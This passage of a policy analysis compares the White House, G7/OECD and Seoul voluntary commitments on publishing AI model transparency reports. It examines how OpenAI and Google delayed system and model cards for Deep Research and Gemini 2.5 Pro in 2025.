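Under Action 3, a company publishes a report for each significant release. In question 3.a.ii, the OECD instead asked how releases are "reflected" in a company's existing reports, so a company can answer by describing a document that it revises once a year. The OECD also asked how often companies update their reports, but not how soon after a release they publish the first version or which releases they count as significant. A company could therefore answer all three questions fully without revealing whether it had ever published a report late.

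### What the four largest developers answered

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed within four days of each other. Their answers to question 3.a are in Anthropic's and OpenAI's submissions, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), and Google's and Microsoft's, both titled *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

| Company | Does it promise a report at launch? | Does it define "significant"? | What does a report cover? |
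|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It describes this as its practice: cards or addendums "with each model release" | No, but its answer covers every model release | One model |
| Microsoft | It describes something close: model cards "when new models are released" or significantly updated | No | A model, a platform service or an application, each with its own kind of document |
| OpenAI | No | Partly: releases that "advance the frontier of capabilities" or bring new risks | A launch, which may be a model, a product or a feature |
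| Google | No: model cards and technical reports come out "regularly" | No | One model or family in some documents, the whole company in its annual report |

Anthropic's answer is the firmest, because "with" most naturally means at the same time and the company did not limit the practice to its best models or to final versions. An "addendum" could be short, though, and the company did not say when it would publish one instead of a full card. Anthropic answered most of the questionnaire, including the question about how often it updates its reports, by pointing to its Transparency Hub, a section of its website.

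Microsoft's use of "when" is a little looser, and its sentence covers only "models that we train and deploy". Many of Microsoft's products run on OpenAI's models. Microsoft describes the cloud service that offers those models to customers in a "Transparency Note", first published in 2022 and revised in May 2024 to take account of GPT-4o. A major new model can therefore lead Microsoft to revise a document about the service, while readers have to go to OpenAI for a report on the model itself. Microsoft applied "significant" only to updates and didn't say how large a change has to be to qualify.

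OpenAI came closest to defining a significant release. It wrote that it "typically" issues a system card when a significant new release would "advance the frontier of capabilities" or bring risks that earlier releases did not have. This could explain what "significant" means, or it could mean that some significant releases get no card. Either way, a cheaper model with no new abilities or risks would not normally get one, even if hundreds of millions of people used it. OpenAI also brought back the frontier test that the G7 had dropped, and again did not say whether the frontier was the industry's or the company's own.

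OpenAI's reports covered more kinds of release than commitment 6 clearly requires. Its submission links to twelve documents, several of which are not strictly about new models. These include a card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that analyses images; a card for Operator, a product that uses a web browser on the user's behalf; and an addendum on GPT-4o's image generation. OpenAI evidently thought a new capability in an existing model could deserve its own report. This fits the G7's phrase "new significant releases" better than it fits a rule about new models.

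OpenAI's answer on timing is less satisfactory because it does not say when system cards are published. Elsewhere in the form, OpenAI wrote that senior staff review safety evaluations "before deploying frontier models and other significant launches", but it gave no time for publishing system cards for the same group of launches. In a later statement, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI said that for years it had published system cards "with major releases". That is closer to Anthropic's wording, but OpenAI used "major" instead of "significant" and did not define it there either.

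In 2023, Ee and O'Brien raised the question of which version of a model the published results describe. That question applies to OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on the model over several months, with access to "various snapshots of the model at different stages". A system card therefore has to identify the version used in each test, but neither the G7 nor the OECD asked for that.

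Google's answer is the furthest from Action 3. Asked how new significant releases appear in its reports, the company pointed to its annual Responsible AI Progress Report, which describes how it reduced risks "across different frontier model and product releases". It mentioned its model cards and technical reports in the answer on frequency, and said they contained details of safety evaluations and red-teaming. In that answer, "regularly" could mean on launch day or every few months. The only technical report Google named was for Gemini 1.5, a family of several models. None of the four companies said that one report is enough for a whole family, but Google's example shows that one report sometimes covers several models.

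These answers describe, in the present tense, what the companies were doing, and can hardly be called new promises. The OECD does not check them before publication. They are still useful because each company wrote its own answer for the public record. If Anthropic released a model without a card, a reader could quote its answer against it. Google and OpenAI are much harder to hold to their answers, since "regularly" and "typically" allow almost any delay or omission.

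The length of a submission is a poor guide to how much it commits a company to. Anthropic's submission has 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to an appendix to the Brookings study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), but Anthropic's contains the most definite statement about timing.

### Why a company's yearly report is not a report on a model

Anthropic and OpenAI both called their submissions a "Transparency Report", the name that the G7 used in Action 3 for a report on a release. A submission to the OECD describes a company's general practices, including how it looks for risks, who approves a launch and whether it publishes system cards, whereas a transparency report on a model describes that model's capabilities and test results. A user who wants to know how often a new model gives dangerous advice will not find this in the company's OECD submission, except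 by following a link to the model's own card.

The timing also differs. The OECD published 31 submissions on a single day, 2 October 2026, a month after the cut-off for its next analysis. They included Microsoft's and OpenAI's second submissions, which came more than 17 months after their first. Anthropic's second submission appeared the same day, although the OECD lists it under the second quarter. Developers released many models in the meantime. If these submissions had been the only reports, people could have used a model for over a year and moved on to its successor before reading anything about its safety.

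The submissions fit Action 5 better than Action 3. Action 5 says organisations should disclose their "AI governance and risk management policies", which apply to the whole company and change slowly, so a yearly report suits them well. For Action 3, a submission can at most direct readers to reports published elsewhere. A company could follow Action 3 by publishing a good report with each significant release, without ever filling in the form. It could also fill in the form every year without publishing any test results.

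### What the OECD found in the first submissions

The OECD published its analysis of the first submissions on 25 September 2025. Its summary, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, reports signs of "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency in AI governance", with industry openness supplementing regulation. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), the OECD found that developers increasingly recognised the importance of sharing information about how they manage risk. Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in contracts with their clients.

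The finding about contracts is the most relevant to Action 3, whose heading begins with the word "publicly". A firm that discloses risks only to its customers has not done what the code asks, unless it can argue that its product is not among the most advanced systems or that the risks are too small to need a public report. Disclosure by contract still makes sense for a small firm that sells to a few businesses, and a client who receives a model's test results this way may be better informed than a member of the public who reads a model card.

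The evidence for a cultural shift is weaker. The organisations in the analysis had all volunteered to describe their transparency, so they were probably already more open than the average developer. This was also the first round, so there is no earlier one to compare it with. And Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published model cards or system cards before the OECD contacted them.

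The companies were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found that the submissions varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form. Most questions in the 2025 version had an open text box, so one company could write several paragraphs where another gave a link.

Published figures for the size of the first round also differ, because they count submissions up to different dates:

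- 19 is the number of organisations in the first batch, which the OECD published on 22 April 2025, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by a policy nonprofit. Japan's government calls them companies, but one is Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.
- 20 is the number in the September analysis. The extra one is TELUS Digital, whose submission appeared on 28 May.
- 24 is the number in Bogen and colleagues' table. It adds Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA, which all filed in October or November.
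- 25 is the total for 2025. The last was Infosys, on 29 December.

The OECD now says that the first round produced 25 reports and that its 2025 study analysed them. The study can't have covered all 25, since five appeared after it came out. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* gives an unrelated figure of 20, which is the number of organisations, from 10 countries, that answered the draft questionnaire between July and September 2024.

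### The 2026 questionnaire

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework, with two aims that move it away from reports on individual models. The first was to make the form easier for small and medium-sized firms, mostly by replacing open questions with checkboxes. The second, according to the OECD's press release (2026), was to extend the framework "beyond large model developers" to companies that build applications on models or use them. RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, has since filed a report.

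The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* no longer includes the question about new significant releases. In question 15, organisations state whether they publish reports or technical documentation on the capabilities, limits and appropriate uses of their systems, answering yes, no or not applicable. Those that answer yes then tick what their documentation contains (question 15.A) and how often they usually update it (question 15.B).

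Question 15.B has three possible answers: "At or before major product releases", a fixed interval such as every quarter, or something else that the organisation specifies. The first is the only phrase in the code or either version of the questionnaire that ties the date of a report to a launch. It is stricter than anything in Action 3, because "at or before" excludes a report published a few weeks later. But the OECD does not say that this answer is better than the others. It also concerns updates to documentation, and "major product" is no clearer than "significant release". The form's instructions allow only one answer, so a company that publishes a card at every launch and a general report every year has to choose between them or explain its practice under "other".

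Question 15.A makes it easier to look thorough. An organisation ticks a box if the information appears in its public documentation "for any of your AI products". A company that published red-teaming results for one model and nothing for its next five could truthfully tick the box for red-teaming. The wording on safety evaluations also changed, from "details and results" in the 2025 form to a "summary of results" in the new one.

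The new form improves on the old one by asking for links or references that show where the organisation has published each kind of information. With a link, a reader can check which model a system card describes and compare the card's date with the launch date. The 2025 form's question on transparency reports did not ask for links, although OpenAI supplied a list of its system cards anyway.

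## The Seoul commitments of May 2024 and how the three texts compare

Three days before the G7 issued its code of conduct, the British government published a list of safety practices that included when to publish transparency reports. No company had to accept the list. Seven months later, sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments with Britain and South Korea. They promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a standing policy on severe risks, by a fixed date. They set no date for reports on models, and promised less about those reports than the White House signatories had in 2023.

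### Britain's list of October 2023

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) five days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The document covers nine areas of practice for frontier AI companies, six of which overlap with the White House commitments. In the section on model reporting, the government suggests that at the "point of deployment" companies share details of a model, its risks and the steps they have taken to reduce them. Government authorities would receive the full details, and the public would get some of them in a transparency report "such as a model card".

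This is clearer about timing than anything in the White House commitments or the G7 code. The government also compared model documentation to medicine leaflets and food nutrition labels, which reach buyers with the product. It noted that transparency reports had already "accompanied a number of recent major model releases".

The meaning of "deployment" is less clear. Elsewhere in the paper, the government treated deployment as a series of stages, from use by a company's own staff, through public access over an API, to open release of the weights. A company that opened a preview in March and declared the model final in June could argue for either month as the date of deployment.

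The government's list of what companies could share is longer than the list in any of the three pledges. It includes:

- the training data and any biases in it
- how the company tested the model, including the time it spent, how independent the testers were and how much access they had
- the results of internal and outside evaluations
- the capabilities and risks of the "final, public-release model", before and after the company added safeguards
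- plans for monitoring the model after release

By specifying the final model, the government answered Ee and O'Brien's question about which version the results should describe.

The public version could still be much shorter than the full one. The government advised companies to remove anything that exposed a model's weaknesses or helped spread dangerous capabilities, unless publishing it would sufficiently reduce the risk. It also advised them to remove commercially sensitive information, such as detailed descriptions of training data. None of this was binding. The government called the paper a "potential menu" and wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted".

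### What the companies answered before Bletchley

The UK government had asked several companies for their safety policies, and it lists replies from the same seven companies that accepted the White House commitments in July. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* dates its letter 5 October, three weeks before the government's paper came out, so Anthropic was not responding to the phrase "point of deployment". Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the government's question, which covered what information companies share, with whom and for what purposes, and how they make sure it is accurate, but did not mention timing.

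Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned timing anyway. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* says the company will release model cards "as part of all future model releases", a promise that isn't limited to significant releases. Anthropic's later answer to the OECD only describes its current practice.

OpenAI (2023) said it had published a system card before releasing DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, and another before making GPT-4's image analysis available there. It called DALL·E 3 its "first major public release of a new model" since accepting the commitments, and mentioned the GPT-4 card separately. This suggests that OpenAI took "new" to describe the model, not the release, and didn't think the commitments required the GPT-4 card.

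Meta (2023) had released a research paper, a model card and a developer guide with Llama 2, a downloadable language model. In its answer on model reporting, Meta cited commitment 2, about sharing information among companies and governments, but not commitment 6. It is therefore hard to tell whether Meta thought the White House commitments required the model card.

Google and Microsoft were vaguer. Google DeepMind (2023) said it had published model cards for "many of our leading models" inside technical papers, so the cards came out when the papers did, and that it was still working out what to disclose about future models. Microsoft said its Transparency Note for customers who use OpenAI's models builds on OpenAI's system cards, and advised the government to read the two companies' replies together.

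Amazon's reply is early evidence of a company holding back its report during a preview. In October 2023 Amazon was offering its Titan Text models only to selected customers, and it was using what it learned from them to write an "AI Service Card", its version of a model card. The White House had named Titan in July as one of the "currently released models", when Titan was presumably no further along, so it seems to have been willing to call a model "released" during a limited preview. This weakens the argument that a preview doesn't count as a release. It doesn't show that Amazon owed a report, because commitment 6 covers public releases and the July scope clause excluded existing models.

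In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, scored six of the replies, all but Inflection's, against the 42 practices in the government's paper. They gave Anthropic 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. They found that no company did particularly well on sharing information with governments. They marked Amazon down for not mentioning model cards, which seems harsh because its service cards serve much the same purpose. The scores cover what companies wrote about their policies, mostly on subjects other than model reports, so they are a poor guide to whether a company would publish a report on time.

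### What the Seoul text asks for

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a preamble and eight paragraphs numbered I to VIII. It mentions model reports only in the preamble, where the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" and list eight. These are the eight White House commitments in the same order, each shortened to a phrase. The sixth is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use.

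That phrase is most of the heading of commitment 6 in the White House commitments. The Seoul preamble leaves out the discussion of societal risks, the promise to publish a report for every new significant release, and the list of four things that a report should include. Without that promise, a critic can't use the preamble to ask for the report on a particular model, as they can with the White House commitments. A company that had skipped its latest model could still say that it reports publicly on its models.

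Nine of the original sixteen signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had already accepted the White House text, so they were repeating a commitment, as "affirm" usually implies. Accepting a shorter version in Seoul did not cancel the longer one. The other seven (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai) had not accepted the White House text, so they affirmed only the short phrase.

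The signatories' own description of "current best practices" does not specify when a company should publish its report. A critic could still fairly argue that, in the spirit of the text, a company that published weeks after launch was not following the best practice of the time, since Meta and OpenAI had published documents with or before their launches in 2023 and Anthropic had promised to do the same.

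Despite the short phrase, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes system cards in almost the same language as the White House list, including limits on appropriate use, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The document is OpenAI's account of how it kept its Bletchley and Seoul promises. On timing, OpenAI wrote that it "regularly publishes" system cards for new frontier systems.

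### Paragraphs I, VII and VIII

In paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". Each company should therefore have an assessment of each frontier model by the day it launches. In the next few paragraphs, they promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot do so.

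In paragraph VII, companies promise "public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning paragraphs I to VI. This is arguably a stronger basis for a report on each model than the phrase in the preamble. If a company has promised to assess every frontier model before deployment, transparency about implementation should include telling the public that it did so and what it found.

The other reading is that companies only have to explain their general methods. Paragraph VII comes under a heading about making companies' "approaches to frontier AI safety" transparent, and the UK government used similar words in its press release. A published safety framework and an occasional account of how the company applies it would then be enough. The word "implementation" favours the stricter reading, because publishing a policy doesn't show whether the company followed it. Even on the stricter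 reading, companies have promised no date, and since the thresholds concern severe risks, they could keep to paragraph VII without publishing anything about bias or everyday errors.

Paragraph VII also lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The White House text has no exception for commercial information. The Seoul exception requires a company to weigh its commercial interest against the public's, so it can't withhold a test result simply because a competitor might find it useful. But the company does the weighing itself and doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

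Companies "should still share" the more detailed information with trusted actors, such as their home governments. This could improve oversight even when the public learns nothing, but it does not help a customer deciding whether to use the model.

In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," outside bodies take part in assessing their models' risks, judging whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and checking that the companies follow them. A company that involves no outside bodies can keep this promise by saying so. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, a column from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writes that under this paragraph outside actors should be involved in assessing risk, which is more than the companies agreed to.

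According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-deployment access. The British government said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

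In 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving the British institute access beforehand, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported, although the institute had tested earlier Claude models. That decision did not itself break paragraph VIII, which requires companies only to explain whatever outside involvement there was.

### Which models and companies the text covers

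The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the governments and companies defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They therefore cover a model that only equals the best one, whereas the July White House clause required a model to be more powerful. The definition excludes specialised models and probably image generators.

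Like the White House clause, the definition doesn't say which date's models count for the comparison. The British government used almost the same definition in its October 2023 paper, but wrote "today's most advanced models". The Seoul text leaves out "today's", which makes it easier to read the definition as referring to the best models at any given time. The plural "models" lowers the bar somewhat, since a company could have to match a leading group and not only the single best system. The imaginary firm's 2025 model scored 130 when the market leader scored 160. That model probably counts as frontier AI if it is compared with the models of May 2024. If it is compared with those available in 2025, it probably doesn't, and the firm has promised nothing about it.

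The list of signatories had grown from 16 to 20 by February 2025. The UK government added new names to its official page on 7 February, the Friday before the summit in France. Nvidia, one of the four new signatories, had also accepted the White House commitments, so 10 of the 20 had made the fuller promise about model reports in those commitments.

### A dated framework and an undated report

The Seoul text contains one deadline. The companies promised to publish a safety framework showing how they were meeting the commitments "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in February 2025.

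Several companies were visibly working to that date. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had published an updated framework on 4 February, the week before the summit. OpenAI published an update on its commitments three days later. It had already published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, before companies committed to do so in Seoul. Amazon cites the Seoul commitments in its framework. It is hard to know how many of these documents would have appeared anyway, but the deadline let outsiders check on a particular day whether each signatory had kept its promise.

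The Seoul text sets no deadline for model reports, so a company that publishes its report a month after launch hasn't missed one. The preamble mentions public reporting and sets a deadline for a different commitment, and the British government had suggested suitable wording for launch-day reports seven months earlier. It is therefore difficult to argue that the drafters meant to require reports on launch day but thought it too obvious to write down.

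The published text and the press release don't explain why the drafters set a date for the first safety frameworks but no deadline for reports on new models, so the contrast doesn't show that they approved of late reports. A company publishes its first safety framework once, so a single calendar date works. It launches models repeatedly, on days that nobody knows in advance, so the drafters would have needed a rule tied to each launch and an agreed definition of a launch. They may have left the rule out because the companies resisted it, because they could not agree on that definition, or because they were only summarising practices that other texts described more fully.

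The signatories affirmed that they would report publicly, so a company that never does so for any frontier model has broken its promise, even though the commitments set no deadline. The framework also gives the report a new purpose. If a company says it won't deploy a model above a certain level of risk, people need to see the test results to know whether it kept its word, and they need them most when the model is deployed. British parliamentarians later relied on the Seoul commitments in a letter to Google DeepMind about a late report.

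### The three texts compared

| | White House, 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepted | 7 companies in July, 8 in September, Apple in 2024 | No official list; 25 organisations filed reports on the code in 2025 | 16 companies, 20 by February 2025 |
| Models covered | July: more powerful than the industry frontier. September: more powerful than the company's own best | "The most advanced AI systems", undefined | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced |
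| Event that calls for a report | Each new significant public release in scope | Each new significant release | None |
| Deadline | None | None | None for model reports; February 2025 for safety frameworks |
| Required contents | Four items that reports "should include" | "Meaningful information", with four examples | Capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Permitted omissions | Results on dangerous capabilities, if publishing them would be irresponsible | None stated, but the contents are only examples | In paragraph VII: information that would increase risk, or reveal too much that is commercially sensitive |
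| Duty to update | None | Keep reports up to date | None for model reports; companies explain changes in their approach to paragraphs I to VIII |
| Monitoring | None | A voluntary OECD questionnaire, which the OECD does not check | None; companies explain outside involvement, "if at all" |

The promise to report on models became weaker over these ten months. The White House signatories committed to publishing a report for each significant release. The G7 also tied reports to releases, but wrote that developers "should" publish them. The Seoul commitments neither tie reports to releases nor list what a report should contain, and they include an exception for commercial information.

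The later texts were stronger in other ways. The G7 asked companies to keep their reports up to date and added a way to compare their answers. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess models before deployment, set limits on acceptable risk, and publicly explain any change in their approach. They included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, none of which had accepted the White House text.

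These gains are mostly about how a company manages risk in general. The White House commitments, the oldest of the three texts, are still the most useful for judging whether a company should have published a report on a particular model, provided that the company accepted them and they cover the model. xAI, for example, accepted the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. Its clearest obligation is therefore to have a safety framework, and the argument that it must also publish a report on each new model depends mainly on how one reads the word "implementation" in paragraph VII.

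## Late reports in 2025: Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the dispute over timing

In February 2025, while signatories of the Seoul commitments were publishing safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a major product, without a system card. The following month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model, without a model card. Both companies had accepted the White House and Seoul commitments. They said they had tested for safety before launch, and each published a report about three weeks after launch. Critics called Google's delay a broken promise. Since the pledges set no deadline for these reports, the critics had to argue either that a promise to report on a model implies reporting at launch, or that Google had broken another part of the pledges.

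### Deep Research

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the tool scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. The next best model on OpenAI's list scored 13%, although Deep Research had web access during the test. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use Deep Research.

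OpenAI did not publish a system card that day. On 3 February it added a note to the launch post that it had rated the model "Medium" risk and would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users", who paid $20 a month. It did both on 25 February, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog. TIME later reported a gap of 22 days between the launch and the system card, but the dates on OpenAI's documents give 23.

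This delay is fairly easy to defend. OpenAI said publicly what it was waiting for and then kept to it, and users had its overall risk rating within a day. The launch post also warned that the tool could make up facts, mistake rumours for authoritative information and fail to convey uncertainty. So from the start, users had some of the information covered by commitment 6 of the White House text.

Users had to wait for the rest until OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The card reports that Deep Research was the first model the company had rated medium risk for cybersecurity, the highest rating at which its policy allowed deployment. It also shows a serious weakness in a tool for writing research reports, which users would have wanted to know about on the first day. On deliberately ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, Deep Research was right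 63% of the time, compared with 97% for the older GPT-4o.

OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch to Pro users, and had used the weeks before the wider release to test some risks further. A card published on launch day would therefore have contained less, but OpenAI could have published what it had on 2 February and added the rest later.

Commitment 6 may not have covered the launch. Deep Research was a product built on a model OpenAI had not yet released, and the company's statements before the Bletchley summit suggest it thought the commitment was about new models. OpenAI also called the launch a "limited release", though anyone in the United States willing to pay $200 could use the product.

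### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March to June

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better test of the pledges because Google's launch claims put it within their scope. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, on 25 March 2025, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it Google's "most intelligent AI model" and claimed that it led common tests "by meaningful margins". It also went straight to the top of LMArena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. Google's own figures had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead at fixing software bugs and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ahead at recalling facts. But the test in the July White House clause is which model is more powerful "overall", and by Google's account this one was. It was therefore in scope whether compared with the models of July 2023 or those of March 2025.

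The launch post called the model "experimental" and did not mention safety. The newsletter Transformer pointed this out within days and accused Google of breaking its promises to the US government, quoting commitment 6 and the scope clause. It had asked Google DeepMind for comment but had not heard back when it published.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model |
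| 2 April | 8 | Told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 4 April | 10 | Opened the same model to developers as a "public preview" |
| 16 April | 22 | Published a short model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Added results of tests for severe risks |
| 9 May | 45 | Extended the card to cover an updated preview |
| 17 June | 84 | Declared the model generally available |
| Late June | About 95 | Published a longer technical report |

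The 2 April statement comes from Nolan and Kahn (2025), *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including tests by staff outside the team that built it. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Google had still not published a model card when the article came out a week later.

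The first card has a cover and seven numbered pages, though Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists tests for severe risks among those the company had carried out but gives no results from them. Google wrote that it would publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon".

Google published those results on 28 April, when it expanded the card to 17 pages. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the "alert threshold" for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets alert thresholds as early warnings, below the levels of ability at which a model could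 do severe harm without extra safeguards. Google said it was responding by testing its models more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

The date of the technical report is less clear. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, places it in late June, "months after the full version was released". That gap can't be right, because Doshi (2025), in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, announced general availability on 17 June. A report published in late June would have followed the final version by two weeks at most, and the first public release by about three months. Google posted the report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), to an archive of research papers in July and was still revising it in December.

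The length of Google's delay therefore depends on what counts as a report. It was 22 days if any model card counts, and 34 days if the report has to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, which the White House text says a report should include. The technical report, which Google itself treated as the full account, took about three months.

### Google's defence and the meaning of "experimental"

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because the release was experimental. According to TIME's summary of the interview, Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, and then publishes a card at the "production launch". Doshi said Google had already run its safety tests.

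Two weeks later, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). By then Google was calling the model a preview and said a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version was available to everyone.

This argument has some merit. Google released updated previews of the model in May and June, and the May version was better at writing code and slightly worse at some mathematics. A card written in March would have described a version that Google replaced six weeks later. Google's results also changed when it improved its tests. In the April card, the March version broke Google's content rules in text conversations 3.6 percentage points less often than an older Gemini model. In the May card, the improvement for the same version was 7.0 points,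 while its improvement on questions about images had shrunk from 4.2 points to 0.8. Google warned that the old and new figures were not directly comparable.

But the release did not stay limited for long. TIME reported that, days before Doshi gave the interview, Google had opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". A company can reasonably say that a few thousand testers are helping it finish a model, but this is much harder to say about everyone with a Google account. People using the March version also needed information about that specific version.

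Google also relabelled the model twice without changing it. In a footnote to the May card, Google explains that the model it had called "Preview" in April was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)". Its *Release notes* for developers list the same March version as a public preview released on 4 April. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, later told developers that the generally available model had "no changes" from the preview of 5 June.

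Google also did not publish the card when Doshi's explanation suggested it would. If a card is due at the production launch, and that means general availability, Google was two months early. The dates better fit a rule that a card is due when a model moves from experimental to preview, although by that rule Google was 12 days late.

It would also explain why Google DeepMind's page of model cards has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to the footnote, "was released as an experimental model only". The footnote implies that an experimental release does not get its own card, so a company can delay a report for as long as it calls the model experimental. Some information may still come out later. The severe-risk section of Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it with 2.0 Pro, but by then the newer model was already available.

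The page of model cards is little help in checking for delays because it gives only one date for each card, usually that of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that date is 27 June 2025. A reader who saw only this list would not know that Google had published the model's first card in April, or that the model had been public since March.

### The parliamentarians' letter

In an open letter on 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The letter was organised by PauseAI UK, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, and its volunteers wrote to their MPs asking them to sign. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. The campaign's page now lists 63 names. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group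 was also concerned about other companies, but had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

TIME and Nolan both date the Seoul summit to February 2024 in their reports on the letter. It took place in May 2024.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) cites only one paragraph of the Seoul text by number, paragraph VIII, which covers the role of outsiders such as governments in assessing risk. The letter also quotes, without giving paragraph numbers, the promise in paragraph I to assess models "before deploying" them and the promise of "public transparency" in paragraph VII. It doesn't quote the preamble's phrase about public reports on models.

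They made three requests:

- Google should define "deployment" so that it includes any model the public can use.
- It should publish "a specific timeline" for releasing safety reports on all future models.
- For each model, it should name the government agencies and independent groups that tested it, and say when they did so.

The request for a timeline suggests that the signatories did not think the Seoul text already set a date for model reports, since they could otherwise have asked Google to keep to it. The letter is also slightly imprecise in saying that the model card appeared "a month later". The gap was 22 days, although the fuller version did take more than a month.

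In its background document *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI argues that Google broke the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing its first report weeks after release and not mentioning outside testing in it. It says Google "explicitly" broke paragraph VIII because the company would not say whether governments had tested the model, even when journalists asked directly. The 28 April revision did mention "third party external testers" but did not name them.

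Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that Google's models go through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.) The company also named three of the other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

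But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, so the institute could not have found problems for Google to fix before then. Google's general statement about its "development process" had given a different impression. Some of Google's critics concluded that no outsider had tested the model before launch, which is plausible, but TIME did not report when the other three groups had access.

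Google partly met the third request with this reply, five months after the release. It did not announce a definition of deployment or a timetable for reports.

### Does a promise without a date mean a report at launch?

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses how well the leading developers handle safety, objected to the letter when it came out. He wanted more openness from AI companies but was not convinced that Google had broken its word. He pointed out that the Seoul signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, but not necessarily at the time of deployment. He said the same of the White House promise to publish reports for new releases. He thought Google might have broken the promise to assess risks before deploying a model, depending on how one reads that promise and what testing Google had done.

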